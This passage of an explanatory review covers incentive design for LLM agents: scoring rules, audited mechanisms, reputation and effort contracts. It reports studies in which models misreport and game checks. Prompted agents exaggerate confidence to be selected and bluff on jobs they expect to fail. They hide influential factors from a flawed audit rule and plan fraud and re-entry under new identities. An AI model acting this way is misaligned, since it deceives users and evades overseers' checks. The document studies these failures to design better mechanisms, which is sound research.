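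A rule's simplicity doesn't fully explain how truthfully models report under it. Gemini was more truthful under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance than under top trading cycles, even though the adjusted version is at least as complicated and an applicant can sometimes gain by misreporting under it. GPT-5.2 was more truthful under top trading cycles. Some laboratory studies have also found people highly truthful under top trading cycles, so a model may still misreport under a rule that people find intuitive.

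Hoshino and colleagues also varied the story used to present the rules. Truthful reports were about 4 percentage points less common on average when the applicants were job seekers than when they were students or parents choosing a nursery, and the difference came mainly from GPT-5.2, which ran without extended reasoning. The prompt listed the same preferences in each story, so the false rankings look more like errors in acting on those preferences than a change in the agent's own goals.

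Models have more trouble when the best move requires them to anticipate others. In *AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026), agents report their competence and can vote on who does a job or delegate that vote to a neighbour. The rules pay each agent for its marginal contribution. GPT-4o-mini chose the payoff-maximising delegate 46 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72 per cent and GPT-5-mini 81 per cent. A higher score doesn't mean greater honesty, because the rules let an agent that delegates overstate its competence if the neighbour can back up the claim.

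The agents in the auction experiments were prompted to earn a profit. The results therefore suggest that an agent told to bid for its owner's profit will often respond to the payment rule, but they don't show that an agent told only to repair the refund software would.

A coordinator could run the refund auction with a rising charge instead of sealed bids. It would offer each agent 10 minus the charge if the patch works, and collect the charge from the agent if the patch fails. The charge would start at zero and rise until only one agent remained. At each step, an agent would only have to choose between the current offer and walking away. B would leave at 5, and A would take the job on the same terms as in the sealed version. None of these studies tested this auction with agents that had to estimate their own chances. If B believed its chance was 0.9, it would outlast A, which would leave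 at 6, and take the job at a loss.

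## Confidence reports that decide who is chosen

Auctions that pay for results reward an honest overall score, but not an honest probability. A proper scoring rule does reward an honest probability, as long as the agent cares only about the score the rule gives it. But if the coordinator also uses the report to choose an agent, an agent that benefits from being chosen has a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this conflict and proposes a remedy, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM).

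### When exaggeration pays

Suppose three agents have each written a patch for the refund software, and the coordinator can use only one. Agent A estimates that its patch has a 0.75 chance of working, B 0.70 and C 0.60. The coordinator picks the patch with the highest reported chance and rewards every agent with a Brier score. If all three report honestly, the coordinator picks A's patch, and B's expected score, by its own estimate, is 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79.

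If B reports 0.76, the coordinator picks B's patch instead. B's expected score falls by only 0.06² = 0.0036, and B gains whatever selection is worth to it. In general, an agent that gets itself selected by exaggerating by *d* changes its expected payoff by

gain = *b* − η × *d*²

where *b* is the benefit of selection and η is the weight on the score. Exaggerating pays whenever *b* is greater than η × *d*². With a weight of 1, any benefit above 0.0036 is enough for B.

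A heavier weight doesn't solve the problem in general, because the penalty for exaggerating shrinks with the square of the exaggeration while the benefit of being selected stays the same. If selection is worth 1, the weight has to exceed 277 to deter B and 10,000 to deter an agent that needs to exaggerate by only 0.01. Whatever the weight, some agents could be close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating.

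Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, derive the same condition for an agent that may act without human approval if its stated confidence passes a threshold. They also show that training can inflate the agent's reports without the agent calculating anything. Suppose developers train a model on a Brier score plus a reward for approval, and its reports scatter around the true probability in a bell curve. Higher reports win approval more often, so training pushes the average report above the true probability.

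### Taking the benefit back

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster's relative owns the hall, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can remove that reason by paying the forecaster according to a proper scoring rule and subtracting whatever the forecaster gains from the choice of venue, which leaves only the score to maximise.

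Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring (CPS). In the refund case, the coordinator would charge B exactly the value B gets from being selected.

The mayor has to know the forecaster's stake. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows it only roughly, the forecaster can gain at most twice the range of uncertainty by misreporting. But even a small gain can justify a large exaggeration. If the coordinator undercharges B by 0.05 and the score has a weight of 1, B can gain by exaggerating by up to √0.05, or about 0.22.

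An expert may also refuse to take part because the scheme takes away a benefit it might otherwise have received. To rule this out, the principal must make honest participation worth at least as much to the expert as its favourite decision.

### What the audited mechanism adds

Zhou and colleagues keep the compensation and the Brier score, and add a reward for results and the pivot charge used in VCG auctions:

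payment = − benefit of selection + value of the result − pivot charge + η × Brier score

If the coordinator picks B's patch, B loses 0.75, the value the coordinator expected from A's patch, and earns 1 if its own patch works. B expects its patch to be worth 0.70, so it expects a net loss of 0.05 from displacing A. The table shows B's expected payoff when selection is worth 1 and the score has a weight of 1.

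| B's report | Brier score and selection benefit | CPS | APSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| 0.74 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| 0.76 | 1.786 | 0.786 | 0.736 |
| 0.99 | 1.706 | 0.706 | 0.656 |

Agents do best by reporting honestly under both CPS and APSM, but they lose more under APSM when a mistake changes which patch the coordinator picks. If B displaces A, B loses less than 0.004 under CPS and about 0.054 under APSM.

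Under APSM, B does best by reporting its true belief. Apart from the score and an amount that B can't influence, B's expected payoff is the true expected value of its own selected work plus the reported value of its rivals' selected work. The coordinator maximises the same sum, but uses B's report in place of B's true belief. If B reports its true belief, the coordinator therefore maximises B's payoff, whatever the rivals report.

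But many other reports may lead to the same selection. In one simulated case without the Brier score, an agent with a belief of 0.165 did equally well with any report from 0.01 to 0.36. Adding the score makes the agent's actual belief the only best report.

An agent that calculates imperfectly will still report something near its belief. If its choice earns slightly less than the best available payoff, then

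error in the report ≤ √(payoff lost ÷ η)

With a weight of 1, if an agent loses 0.01, its report can be off by at most 0.1. The same bound applies to CPS, so APSM's advantage is that agents lose more for mistakes that change the selection.

### Auditing a random sample

The coordinator can audit each patch with a fixed probability, such as 0.3, instead of checking every one, and divide the rewards for results and accuracy by that probability. An honest B that isn't selected then receives about 3.03 if an audit finds that its patch works, 1.70 if an audit finds that it fails, and nothing if there is no audit. Its average reward is still 0.79.

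Rarer audits make the payments more volatile. At an audit rate of 0.1, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in one of Zhou and colleagues' two test environments and 30 times as high in the other, and more than half of the rounds had no audit. The proof assumes that agents care only about average payoffs, but an operator paid in real money might object to this much risk.

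The chance of an audit also must not depend on the report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each fact in a question influenced their answer. A checker changes some of the facts to see whether the answer changes, and penalises inaccurate reports. If the checker mostly tests the facts that the model calls important, the model can avoid penalties by calling them unimportant. A simulated agent that maximised its payoff did this for 37 per cent of the facts. When the checker spread a tenth of its audits evenly over all the facts, about 98 per cent of the reports were truthful.

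The coordinator must also be able to audit patches it didn't pick. It can do this when every agent finishes its work before the selection, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but not when only the chosen agent does the job. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule can reliably make forecasters honest if a principal always takes the option with the best forecast. Lovén and colleagues describe one known fix, which is to give every option some chance of selection and scale up the scores of unlikely choices. With this fix, the coordinator in the refund job would sometimes have to hire an agent it expected to do worse.

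### What models did without a calculator

Zhou and colleagues tested the incentive on 200 web searches. For each search, six agents found documents and the platform selected two of the agents. Of the six, two ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on small Qwen3 models. Each agent first stated its confidence in its documents, then gave a final confidence report under one of three payoff rules.

| Payoff rule | Average rise over the neutral request | Average distance from earlier confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
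|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | – | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Selection benefit | 0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The selection benefit clearly caused exaggeration. It was only a stated reward, but it changed which report would earn the highest reward, much like the penalty in Zaman and colleagues' bargaining game. The result doesn't show that models try to be chosen when no payoff is described.

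The Brier score helped more than the theory predicts. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so exaggerating could reduce an agent's payoff from the score by at most 1. Nearly every agent below the cutoff could therefore have gained by exaggerating enough to get in, if its rivals' reports stayed the same. Yet only about half crossed the cutoff. The others may have given accuracy more weight than the payoffs justified, or may not have worked out the trade-off.

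### What models did with a calculator

In the second experiment, a tool listed the expected payoff of up to sixteen possible reports. It didn't mark the best one, and the model still chose what to submit.

| Scheme | Crossed the cutoff | Average distance from earlier confidence | Chose a best-paying report | Same agents selected in the same order | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score and selection benefit | 75.3% | 0.325 | 78.3% | 0.0% | 0.729 |
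| CPS | 2.1% | 0.007 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 0.412 |
| APSM | 0.8% | 0.014 | 86.7% | 85.5% | 0.403 |

Both compensated schemes almost eliminated exaggeration. Under the uncompensated score, however, 75.3 per cent of agents crossed the cutoff with the tool, compared with 51.6 per cent without it. This suggests that some models in the first experiment didn't exaggerate because they hadn't done the arithmetic. The tool runs also gave each model its rivals' reports, which would have helped it report a confidence just above the cutoff.

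Zhang and colleagues found that five larger Qwen and DeepSeek models similarly depended on listed payoffs. When a menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always hid important factors under the flawed audit rule and told the truth under the sound one. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. A sound rule may therefore have little effect on models that don't work out what it rewards.

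### Why the simpler scheme sometimes did better

APSM was more robust than CPS in simulations where Zhou and colleagues had software choose each report and added random errors to its payoff estimates. The selection changed in 18.6 per cent of cases under CPS and 11.2 per cent under APSM. Increasing the weight on the CPS score to match APSM's range of payoffs barely narrowed the gap. CPS matched APSM's robustness only at a weight of about 8, which would make the score payments about eight times as large.

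APSM was also less affected when the platform misjudged the benefit of selection. With a 5 per cent error, it preserved the correct selection 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for CPS. As the refund example shows, this is because if the coordinator undercharges by 0.05, B gains under CPS by displacing a rival up to 22 points ahead, but under APSM only by displacing one up to about 5 points ahead.

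The models did not show the same pattern. They chose the report with the highest reward less often under APSM than under CPS, and their reports matched the correct selection 7 percentage points less often (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). The simulations had assumed errors of the same size under both schemes, but the models' errors evidently differed.

One likely reason is that CPS payoffs are simpler. They depend only on the agent's report and its belief, and fall steadily as the report moves away from the belief. APSM payoffs also jump wherever a report changes the ranking. Small payoff differences between reports that leave the ranking unchanged are easy to overlook next to these jumps. The payoffs for B's reports of 0.70 and 0.74 differ by only 0.0016 under both schemes, but the APSM table also contains a drop of about 0.05. Zhou and colleagues don't test this explanation.

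APSM can have fewer cutoff crossings and still match the correct selection less often because the two measures count different mistakes. An agent that understates its confidence may lose its place, which is a mismatch but not an upward crossing of the cutoff. Swapping the first and second agents also counts as a mismatch.

APSM's lower Brier loss of 0.403 is not evidence of greater honesty, because reports that faithfully matched the models' earlier confidence reports would have had a loss of about 0.414. The loss was probably lower because some models reported less confidence than before, which happened to make overconfident reports more accurate.

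### An earlier statement as the true belief

The experiments treat each model's earlier statement as its true belief. But when the researchers asked again with no incentive, the answers differed from the earlier ones by 0.185 on average. The tool runs came within 0.007 and 0.014 of the earlier figure only because the prompt included it and it was also one of the listed reports. These runs show that models will submit a figure they already have if the table lists it as earning the highest reward, but not that the mechanism can elicit a belief the model hasn't already stated.

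*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated probabilities match the beliefs that guide a model's decisions. Models were asked for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The stated probabilities had therefore left out some of the information behind the diagnoses, but they still seem to be a fairly good guide to what strong models act on.

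Even a report that exactly matches an agent's belief may be of little use if the belief is inaccurate. An agent that always reported 0.5 would have a Brier loss of 0.25, much better than the 0.414 for the earlier statements. DeepSeek's loss was 0.138, but the two Qwen models each had a loss above 0.5.

Letting the agents revise their confidence together reduced the average loss to 0.198. But ranking agents by the revised figures gave worse search results, with a quality score of 0.364 instead of 0.453. The revised figures were closer to the truth on average but apparently less useful for telling good documents from bad ones. APSM can pass on such figures without distorting them further, but it can't improve them.

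A coordinator that writes its agents' prompts can take the simpler approach of asking for their confidence before mentioning selection and using that answer. This won't work with agents from outside operators, because those operators know what the report is for and control the instructions. But they could run software that calculates the best report, so the theory fits them better than it fits an unaided model.

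### What the guarantee leaves out

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover outside benefits, collusion, changes in the work itself, or the mechanism's budget. For example, if B's operator can advertise that a large platform selected its agent, the platform may not know how much to subtract for that benefit.

Agents can gain by colluding even in the small refund example. Suppose one company runs both A and B. If B lowers its report from 0.70 to 0.60, it loses 0.01 in expected score, but A's pivot charge falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The company gains a net 0.09, and the coordinator still picks the right patch.

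The budget is also a problem. With honest reports and a weight of 1, the three agents expect a combined payoff of about 2.41 after the selection benefit cancels out, for a patch worth 0.75. The coordinator could subtract 0.75 from every score without changing the best report, which would reduce the total to about 0.16. An honest agent would still expect to earn at least zero, but the reduced payoff wouldn't compensate it for losing a selection benefit it could have had without the scheme.

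The guarantee also assumes that the work is finished before the agents report on it. With a weight of 1, A expects a score of 0.8625 for an honest report on a patch with a 0.75 chance of working. If it submitted an empty patch and reported a zero chance of success, it would receive the maximum score of 1. The Brier score rewards an agent for predicting whether its work will succeed, and an agent can very easily predict a failure it causes deliberately. A principal that wants careful work would need to reward it separately.

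*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proposes a different remedy that needs no compensation. Suppose a principal wants to approve every agent with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and already scores agents' reports with a Brier score of weight 1. If approval is worth 0.09 to an agent, the agent will exaggerate by up to √0.09 = 0.3 to win it. The principal can therefore approve only reports of at least 0.7. Agents with a chance of at least 0.4 will report enough to be approved, while for the rest, the penalty for exaggerating that far would exceed the value of approval.

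This method sorts agents correctly if they all calculate their best report, even though many of the reports are false. But an honest agent with a 0.6 chance of success would report 0.6 and miss out on approval. This is a serious drawback with language models, since about half of the agents in the calculator-free test didn't exaggerate enough to pass the cutoff, even though they would have gained by doing so. The method also fails if approval is worth more than 0.36, because an agent with a chance just below 0.4 would then gain even by claiming certainty. It also needs a score that the agent values, which is missing in settings such as *The Confidence Game* (2026), where the principal can't design payments.

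## Reputation as the only check on overconfident reports

Scores and pivot charges work only if somebody can set the agent's payoffs. An engineer who rents a coding agent from an outside company usually can't. She pays a fee for each job whatever the result, and her only sanction is to stop hiring it. *The Confidence Game*, by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, models this situation mathematically and then puts a language model in the agent's place.

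Suppose a working fix for the refund software is worth 10 to the engineer. She can write it herself at a cost of 6, which always succeeds and leaves her with 4. Or she can pay agent A a fee of 2. If A succeeds with probability *p*, hiring it leaves her with 10*p* − 2, which is more than 4 when *p* is above 0.6. In general,

delegation threshold = 1 − (cost of doing it oneself − fee) ÷ value of success

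which here is 1 − (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

Only A knows its chance of success on a given job. In the version that Arghal and colleagues tested, the chance is 0.85 on an easy job and 0.15 on a hard one, and A reports either "high" or "low". The engineer is unsure whether A is honest and whether it is able. An honest agent always reports its true chance, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over two rounds. An able agent finds 80 per cent of jobs easy, and a weak one 20 per cent. The engineer learns about A from its reports, and also from its results if she hires it. If she does the job herself, she never finds out whether A would have failed.

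### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the engineer expects every agent to be honest. She then takes a "high" report from A to mean that the job is easy for A, and if A fails, she assumes this was one of the 15 per cent of easy jobs that go wrong. A can therefore report "high" on a hard job, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation for honesty.

An honest "low" would earn A nothing and make it look less able, because weak agents have more hard jobs. If the engineer initially thinks A is equally likely to be able or weak, a "high" raises her estimate of the chance that A is able to 80 per cent, and a "low" cuts it to 20. A strategic agent therefore does better now and later by bluffing, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own). The proof excludes cases where the engineer rejects every report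 in the second round even though both sides would gain if she accepted some. If those cases are included, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, but only if A does equally well from either report.

An engineer who expects some bluffing will treat a failure after a "high" report as a sign of dishonesty. Reputation can then restrain A, but only partly.

### When a bluff pays

The second round is the last, so A no longer needs to protect its reputation, and a strategic A always reports "high". The engineer still hires A after a "high" report if she thinks it is likely enough to be honest. If she gives even odds on its ability, that likelihood must be at least 44 per cent.

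A's choice in the first round depends on whether that trust would survive a failure. If it would, A bluffs on every hard job. If one failure would end the trust, a bluff earns the first fee but carries an 85 per cent chance of losing the second. A then bluffs every time only if it values the first fee at more than 85 per cent of the second.

A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard jobs. If no agent did, the engineer would again put failures down to bad luck, and bluffing would be safe. The equilibrium rate of bluffing depends on what the engineer believes, and ranged from 14 to 93 per cent across the cases tested. Making the agent even more patient doesn't lower this rate.

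A strategic agent with a good reputation can therefore bluff more freely, because the engineer is more willing to excuse a failure. Designers of task markets usually hope that a good reputation will discourage bluffing.

### How refusing a job hides evidence

When A says "low" on a hard job, it is in effect refusing the job. A gives up the fee, but the engineer doesn't see A fail. If she expects every strategic agent to say "high", a "low" even proves to her that A is honest, and she will hire A the next time it says "high".

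An agent that wants to hide failures can also under-report, but only if the engineer takes "low" as a better sign than "high". Strategic agents then say "low" on easy jobs so that she hires them, and "high" on some hard jobs so that she turns them down and never sees them fail. Honest agents always say "high" on easy jobs, which tends to make "high" the better sign, so the strategic agents have to outnumber them. A real market seems unlikely to end up in this state, and the tested model under-reported on less than 2 per cent of easy jobs.

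Refusal may be a bigger problem for agents that don't know their own ability. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) studies an expert whose advice the public can judge only when a client acts on it. If effort becomes easier for clients, they try harder, and a failure is then stronger evidence against the expert. The expert may then permanently stop giving advice, so the public learns nothing more about its ability. In a task market, better tests and documentation could similarly make each failure look worse for the agent and lead cautious agents to refuse more work.

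### What a model did when it knew its chances

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model that it was a strategic, capable agent and should maximise its total payoff. It would earn 0.10 each time the user delegated to it and nothing otherwise, and the prompt specified how much each round counted towards the total. They also gave the model its true chance of success, 0.85 or 0.15, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. The model reported only in the first round, and the researchers calculated how a rational user would respond instead of having anyone play the user.

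In about 4,000 reports, the model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the jobs it had been told it would probably fail. The table shows this percentage next to the equilibrium rate for cases where the user would trust the agent at the start.

| Would trust survive a failure? | Weight on first fee: 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: model | 55 | 64 | 58 | 75 |
| Yes: theory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
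| No: model | 57 | 59 | 53 | 69 |
| No: theory | 57 | 57 | 57 | 100 |

At the highest weight, where theory predicts bluffing every time, the model bluffed 72 per cent of the time. The apparent match in the last two rows at lower weights is mostly a coincidence of averages. The theoretical average of 57 per cent combines rates that vary widely with the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52 and 62 per cent. Whether the agent would actually lose its reputation after a failure made little difference. Averaged over the four weights, the model bluffed 63 per cent of the time when its reputation was safe and 60 per cent when it was not.

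The model also had to state the payoff it expected from each report. In states where the user would always delegate after a "high", it put the chance that she would at 68 per cent on average. Where its second fee was guaranteed, it expected only 44 per cent of that fee. When its expected payoffs from the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95 per cent of the time. Its restraint therefore seems to come more from underestimating its payoffs than from any reluctance to mislead, and a model that estimated them more accurately might bluff more.

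The bluffing rate also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions. The headline figure is the lowest of these. Adding a passage explaining that the report would also affect the next round lowered the rate by about 13 percentage points, which suggests that reputation restrains the model somewhat when the prompt draws attention to it.

### Misreporting on real questions

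In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances of being correct. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of them several times, both with a plain request for its confidence and inside the game.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
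| Correct answers among reports of 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19. Nearly two thirds of the increase came from less accurate answers and the rest from higher reported confidence. The cause of the drop in accuracy is unclear. The drop persisted when Arghal and colleagues shortened the game prompt, allowed longer replies or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

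When the model reported less than 60 per cent confidence on a question under the plain request, it reported 60 per cent or more in the game 65 per cent of the time. Some of this could be ordinary variation, because a model's stated confidence changes when someone asks again, and the experiment did not repeat the plain request to measure that. The stronger evidence of harm to the user is that reports in the game no longer separated likely successes from likely failures, because the model claimed complete certainty in 56 per cent of them.

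### What the bluffing costs the user

Hiring A for an easy job leaves the engineer with 8.5 − 2 = 6.5 on average, which is 2.5 more than doing it herself. Hiring it for a hard job leaves her with 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is 4.5 less. One successful bluff therefore cancels the gain from nearly two easy jobs.

Suppose half of all agents are honest, half are able, and strategic agents bluff on 56 per cent of hard jobs. In 100 jobs, 50 are easy and bring her a gain of 125. Of the 50 hard jobs, 25 go to strategic agents, who bluff on 14, reducing her gain by 63, or about half. Knowing the bluffing rate doesn't help her, because she can't tell which 14 of the 64 "high" reports are false, and with 50 of them true she still does best by accepting them all.

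Arghal and colleagues call this kind of loss "information destruction" and use "exploitation" for the loss that a better-informed user could avoid. If every agent were weak and strategic, for example, only 20 of the 100 jobs would be easy and the engineer would accept about 45 bluffs, so she would do better to ignore the agents.

Averaged over all the beliefs tested, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68 per cent of what she could have gained from honest agents. Information destruction accounts for 71 per cent of that loss, so about 48 per cent of the possible gains are out of reach however well she understands the agents. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user is better off without them unless at least 64 per cent are able.

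The 68 per cent estimate depends heavily on the assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which accounts for 66 per cent of the loss. The experiment measured only first-round reports. In the first round alone, the loss is about 46 per cent of that round's gains. This is still large, but it also depends on the mix of agents, because the average gives equal weight to populations with anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent honest agents.

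### How much depends on the instruction to earn fees

The prompt described the model as strategic, told it to maximise its fees and mentioned that its report need not be true. The experiment was not run without these instructions, so it shows how well the model pursues fees when told to, not how often an ordinary coding agent would bluff. In the web-search test by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, no agent got past the cutoff by exaggerating when the request was neutral. Arghal and colleagues reply that a fee-seeking motive could arise without an instruction, since training on users' approval has produced manipulative behaviour in other studies.

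Results from a different kind of market offer them some support. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both experts and consumers. Only the expert knew whether a consumer needed an expensive treatment or a cheap one. In a single round without rules against fraud, experts told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Experts with no stated objective did the same, though their prompt told them to find a strategy for the game, which may have suggested self-interest. Experts told to care about fairness or about the total payoff rarely cheated.

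The objective in the prompt therefore had a large effect, but leaving it blank didn't make the agents honest. A company that rents out agents also writes their instructions, which the engineer usually can't see.

### How much depends on having two rounds

Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for everything that happens later, because the agent always weighs the present fee against the value of its reputation. This describes the agent's choice reasonably well, but a longer relationship gives the user more results to learn from. The user in their model also never hires an agent just to test it, though a sensible engineer might do so at the start.

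In theory, reputation might keep reports honest in longer relationships. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a firm that serves a long series of customers, each only once, and announces to each what it will do. A patient firm can earn a high payoff by building a reputation for keeping its word, provided that customers are unsure what it is currently able to do. The argument relies partly on the firm's conduct showing whether it is honest even when a customer doesn't act on the announcement. This result may not carry over to A's reports, because an engineer who ignores a "high" from A and does the job herself learns nothing about A, and even if she hires A, a failure doesn't prove that it lied.

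More rounds made little difference in Erlei and Meub's markets, some of which ran for 16 rounds. In half of these longer markets, consumers could recognise each expert and remember how it had treated them. This reduced planned under-treatment by only about 6 percentage points among experts with no stated objective, and made almost no difference among self-interested experts. Consumers mostly chose by price and kept returning to experts who had cost them money. Reputation can't restrain an agent if users don't act on it, and real users may be closer to these consumers than to the perfectly rational user in the Confidence Game.

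For reputation to work, the agent also has to connect its losses with its false claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four older models wrote product listings as sellers in an online market. Complaints about invented features lowered a seller's rating and then its sales. The lost sales alone barely changed how much the models invented. The rate of invention fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, when a note after each drop in rating told the seller to reconsider what might have caused it and later prompts included that lesson.

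Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty. But they found that when a version of the note appeared in every round, sellers became honest even where lying had no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the effect. When the prompt simply stated that false claims would hurt ratings and sales, the rate of invention was still around 50 per cent.

Agents may also escape a bad record. Pei (2023) proves in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* that if dishonest firms can easily erase their records, even a small share of them can eliminate what a long-lived firm gains from building a reputation. An agent in Qi and colleagues' task market can similarly leave its record behind by registering again under a new key. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of GPT-4o buyers and sellers and asked the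 sellers about their plans before they acted. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, and 63 per cent of the answers about re-entry showed an intention to return under a new identity. The questions may have suggested these plans to the models, but sellers did commit fraud in about 13 per cent of sales.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim, and received the deposit if the challenge was right. Passing off a poor product as a good one earned a seller 6 without a deposit, but lost the seller 2 if a buyer challenged it successfully, and fraud fell to about 3 per cent of sales. A deposit doesn't depend on the seller having future sales, so it also works in the last round. But it only works for claims that a buyer can check after a single purchase. One failed job doesn't show that a confidence report was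 false, and if agents lost their deposits after every failure, honest agents would also lose theirs when easy jobs went wrong.

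## Paying for careful work when effort cannot be seen

An agent can report its chance of success truthfully and then do careless work. Careful work uses more computing, and the customer sees only the text that comes back, so the company that runs the agent (the provider) can profit from carelessness.

A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it sold. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know what the operators intended, and their figures are not evidence about official providers.

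A provider can also bill for more tokens than it used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) explains that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, so a provider can raise the bill without changing a word. Charging by the character removes this incentive because the customer can count characters, but it doesn't stop the provider from using a cheaper model or writing a longer answer.

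### The bonus that makes care pay

Suppose the shop hires A's provider to fix the refund software. Careful work succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs the provider 3, while careless work succeeds with probability 0.6 and costs 1. The shop can see whether the patch works but not how the provider produced it. Under a fixed fee, the provider saves 2 by being careless. If the shop instead pays a bonus for a working patch, care is worthwhile for the provider when

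0.9 × bonus − 3 ≥ 0.6 × bonus − 1

The bonus must therefore be at least the extra cost of care divided by the extra chance of success, which is 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.67.

At that bonus, the provider receives 6 on average for work that costs it 3. If a working patch is worth 10, the shop keeps 9 − 6 = 3. It would do better to pay a flat fee of 1 and accept careless work, which leaves it with 6 − 1 = 5. A bonus alone is better for the shop than the flat fee only if a working patch is worth more than about 16.7.

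The shop can avoid overpaying if the provider is willing to risk a loss. It could pay the provider 3.67 for a working patch and charge it 3 for a broken one. The difference between the two outcomes is still 6.67, so care is still worthwhile for the provider, but the average payment falls to 3 and the shop keeps 6. The refund auction also rewards care, since A received 5 for a working patch and lost 5 for a broken one, a difference of 10.

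These figures assume that the shop can always tell whether a patch works. If its test is sometimes wrong, care has less effect on the chance of passing, so the shop has to offer a larger bonus.

| Working patches that pass | Broken patches that pass | Smallest bonus for a pass | Average payment for careful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| 90% | 20% | 9.52 | 7.90 |
| 80% | 40% | 16.67 | 12.67 |

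With the worst of these tests, the shop would pay more on average than a working patch is worth. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a better test can also cost more than it saves, and proposes running a cheap check first and using the result to decide whether to run a detailed one. For example, the shop could use the worst test as a first check, send a reliable reviewer only the patches that pass, and pay a bonus of 8.33 for each patch the reviewer confirms. The average payment for careful work would fall back to 6, and the reviewer could skip about a quarter of the careful patches.

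A real provider chooses both a model and the number of tokens it may use. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a contract that gives the provider a share of the value of its answers. A larger share leads the provider to spend more tokens, and above some threshold it may switch to the better model. For two small Llama models answering mathematics questions, they put this threshold at 37 per cent. By their formulas, a customer offering that share gets about 70 per cent accuracy and keeps value equivalent to 45 percentage points of accuracy. The best contract for the smaller model offers only a 14 per cent share, but accuracy is then 43 per cent and the customer keeps the equivalent of 37 points. With another pair of models, even a 100 per cent share would not justify using the more expensive model.

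Sreenivas and Larson also had a learning algorithm make the provider's choices by trial and error. It switched between the Llama models at a share of 41 per cent, close to the prediction. A language model given the same decision mostly chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

### Competing for a million queries

A customer can reward a provider with future business instead of a bonus. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who sends a long series of queries, each to one of several providers with public prices per token. The chosen provider secretly picks a model and may report more tokens than it generated. The customer pays for the reported tokens, judges the value of the answer and decides which provider gets the next query.

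Their rule has four phases:

1. Each provider answers the same number of test queries, and the customer records the average value of its answers minus the bill.
2. The best performer gets most of the remaining queries. The customer tells it the runner-up's average and drops it if its own average falls clearly below that.
3. Each provider gets a batch of queries that nobody checks. The best performer gets its batch only if it lasted through the second phase.
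4. Each provider gets another unchecked batch, which is larger if it served the customer well in the test.

In the unchecked phases, a provider does best by giving worthless answers and billing for the maximum length. Cao and colleagues intend this profit as the reward for earlier good behaviour. They set the size of the last batch so that each dollar of net value in the test earns the provider two dollars of free billing later. A provider that pads its test bill by $1 therefore gains $1 in the test and loses $2 later.

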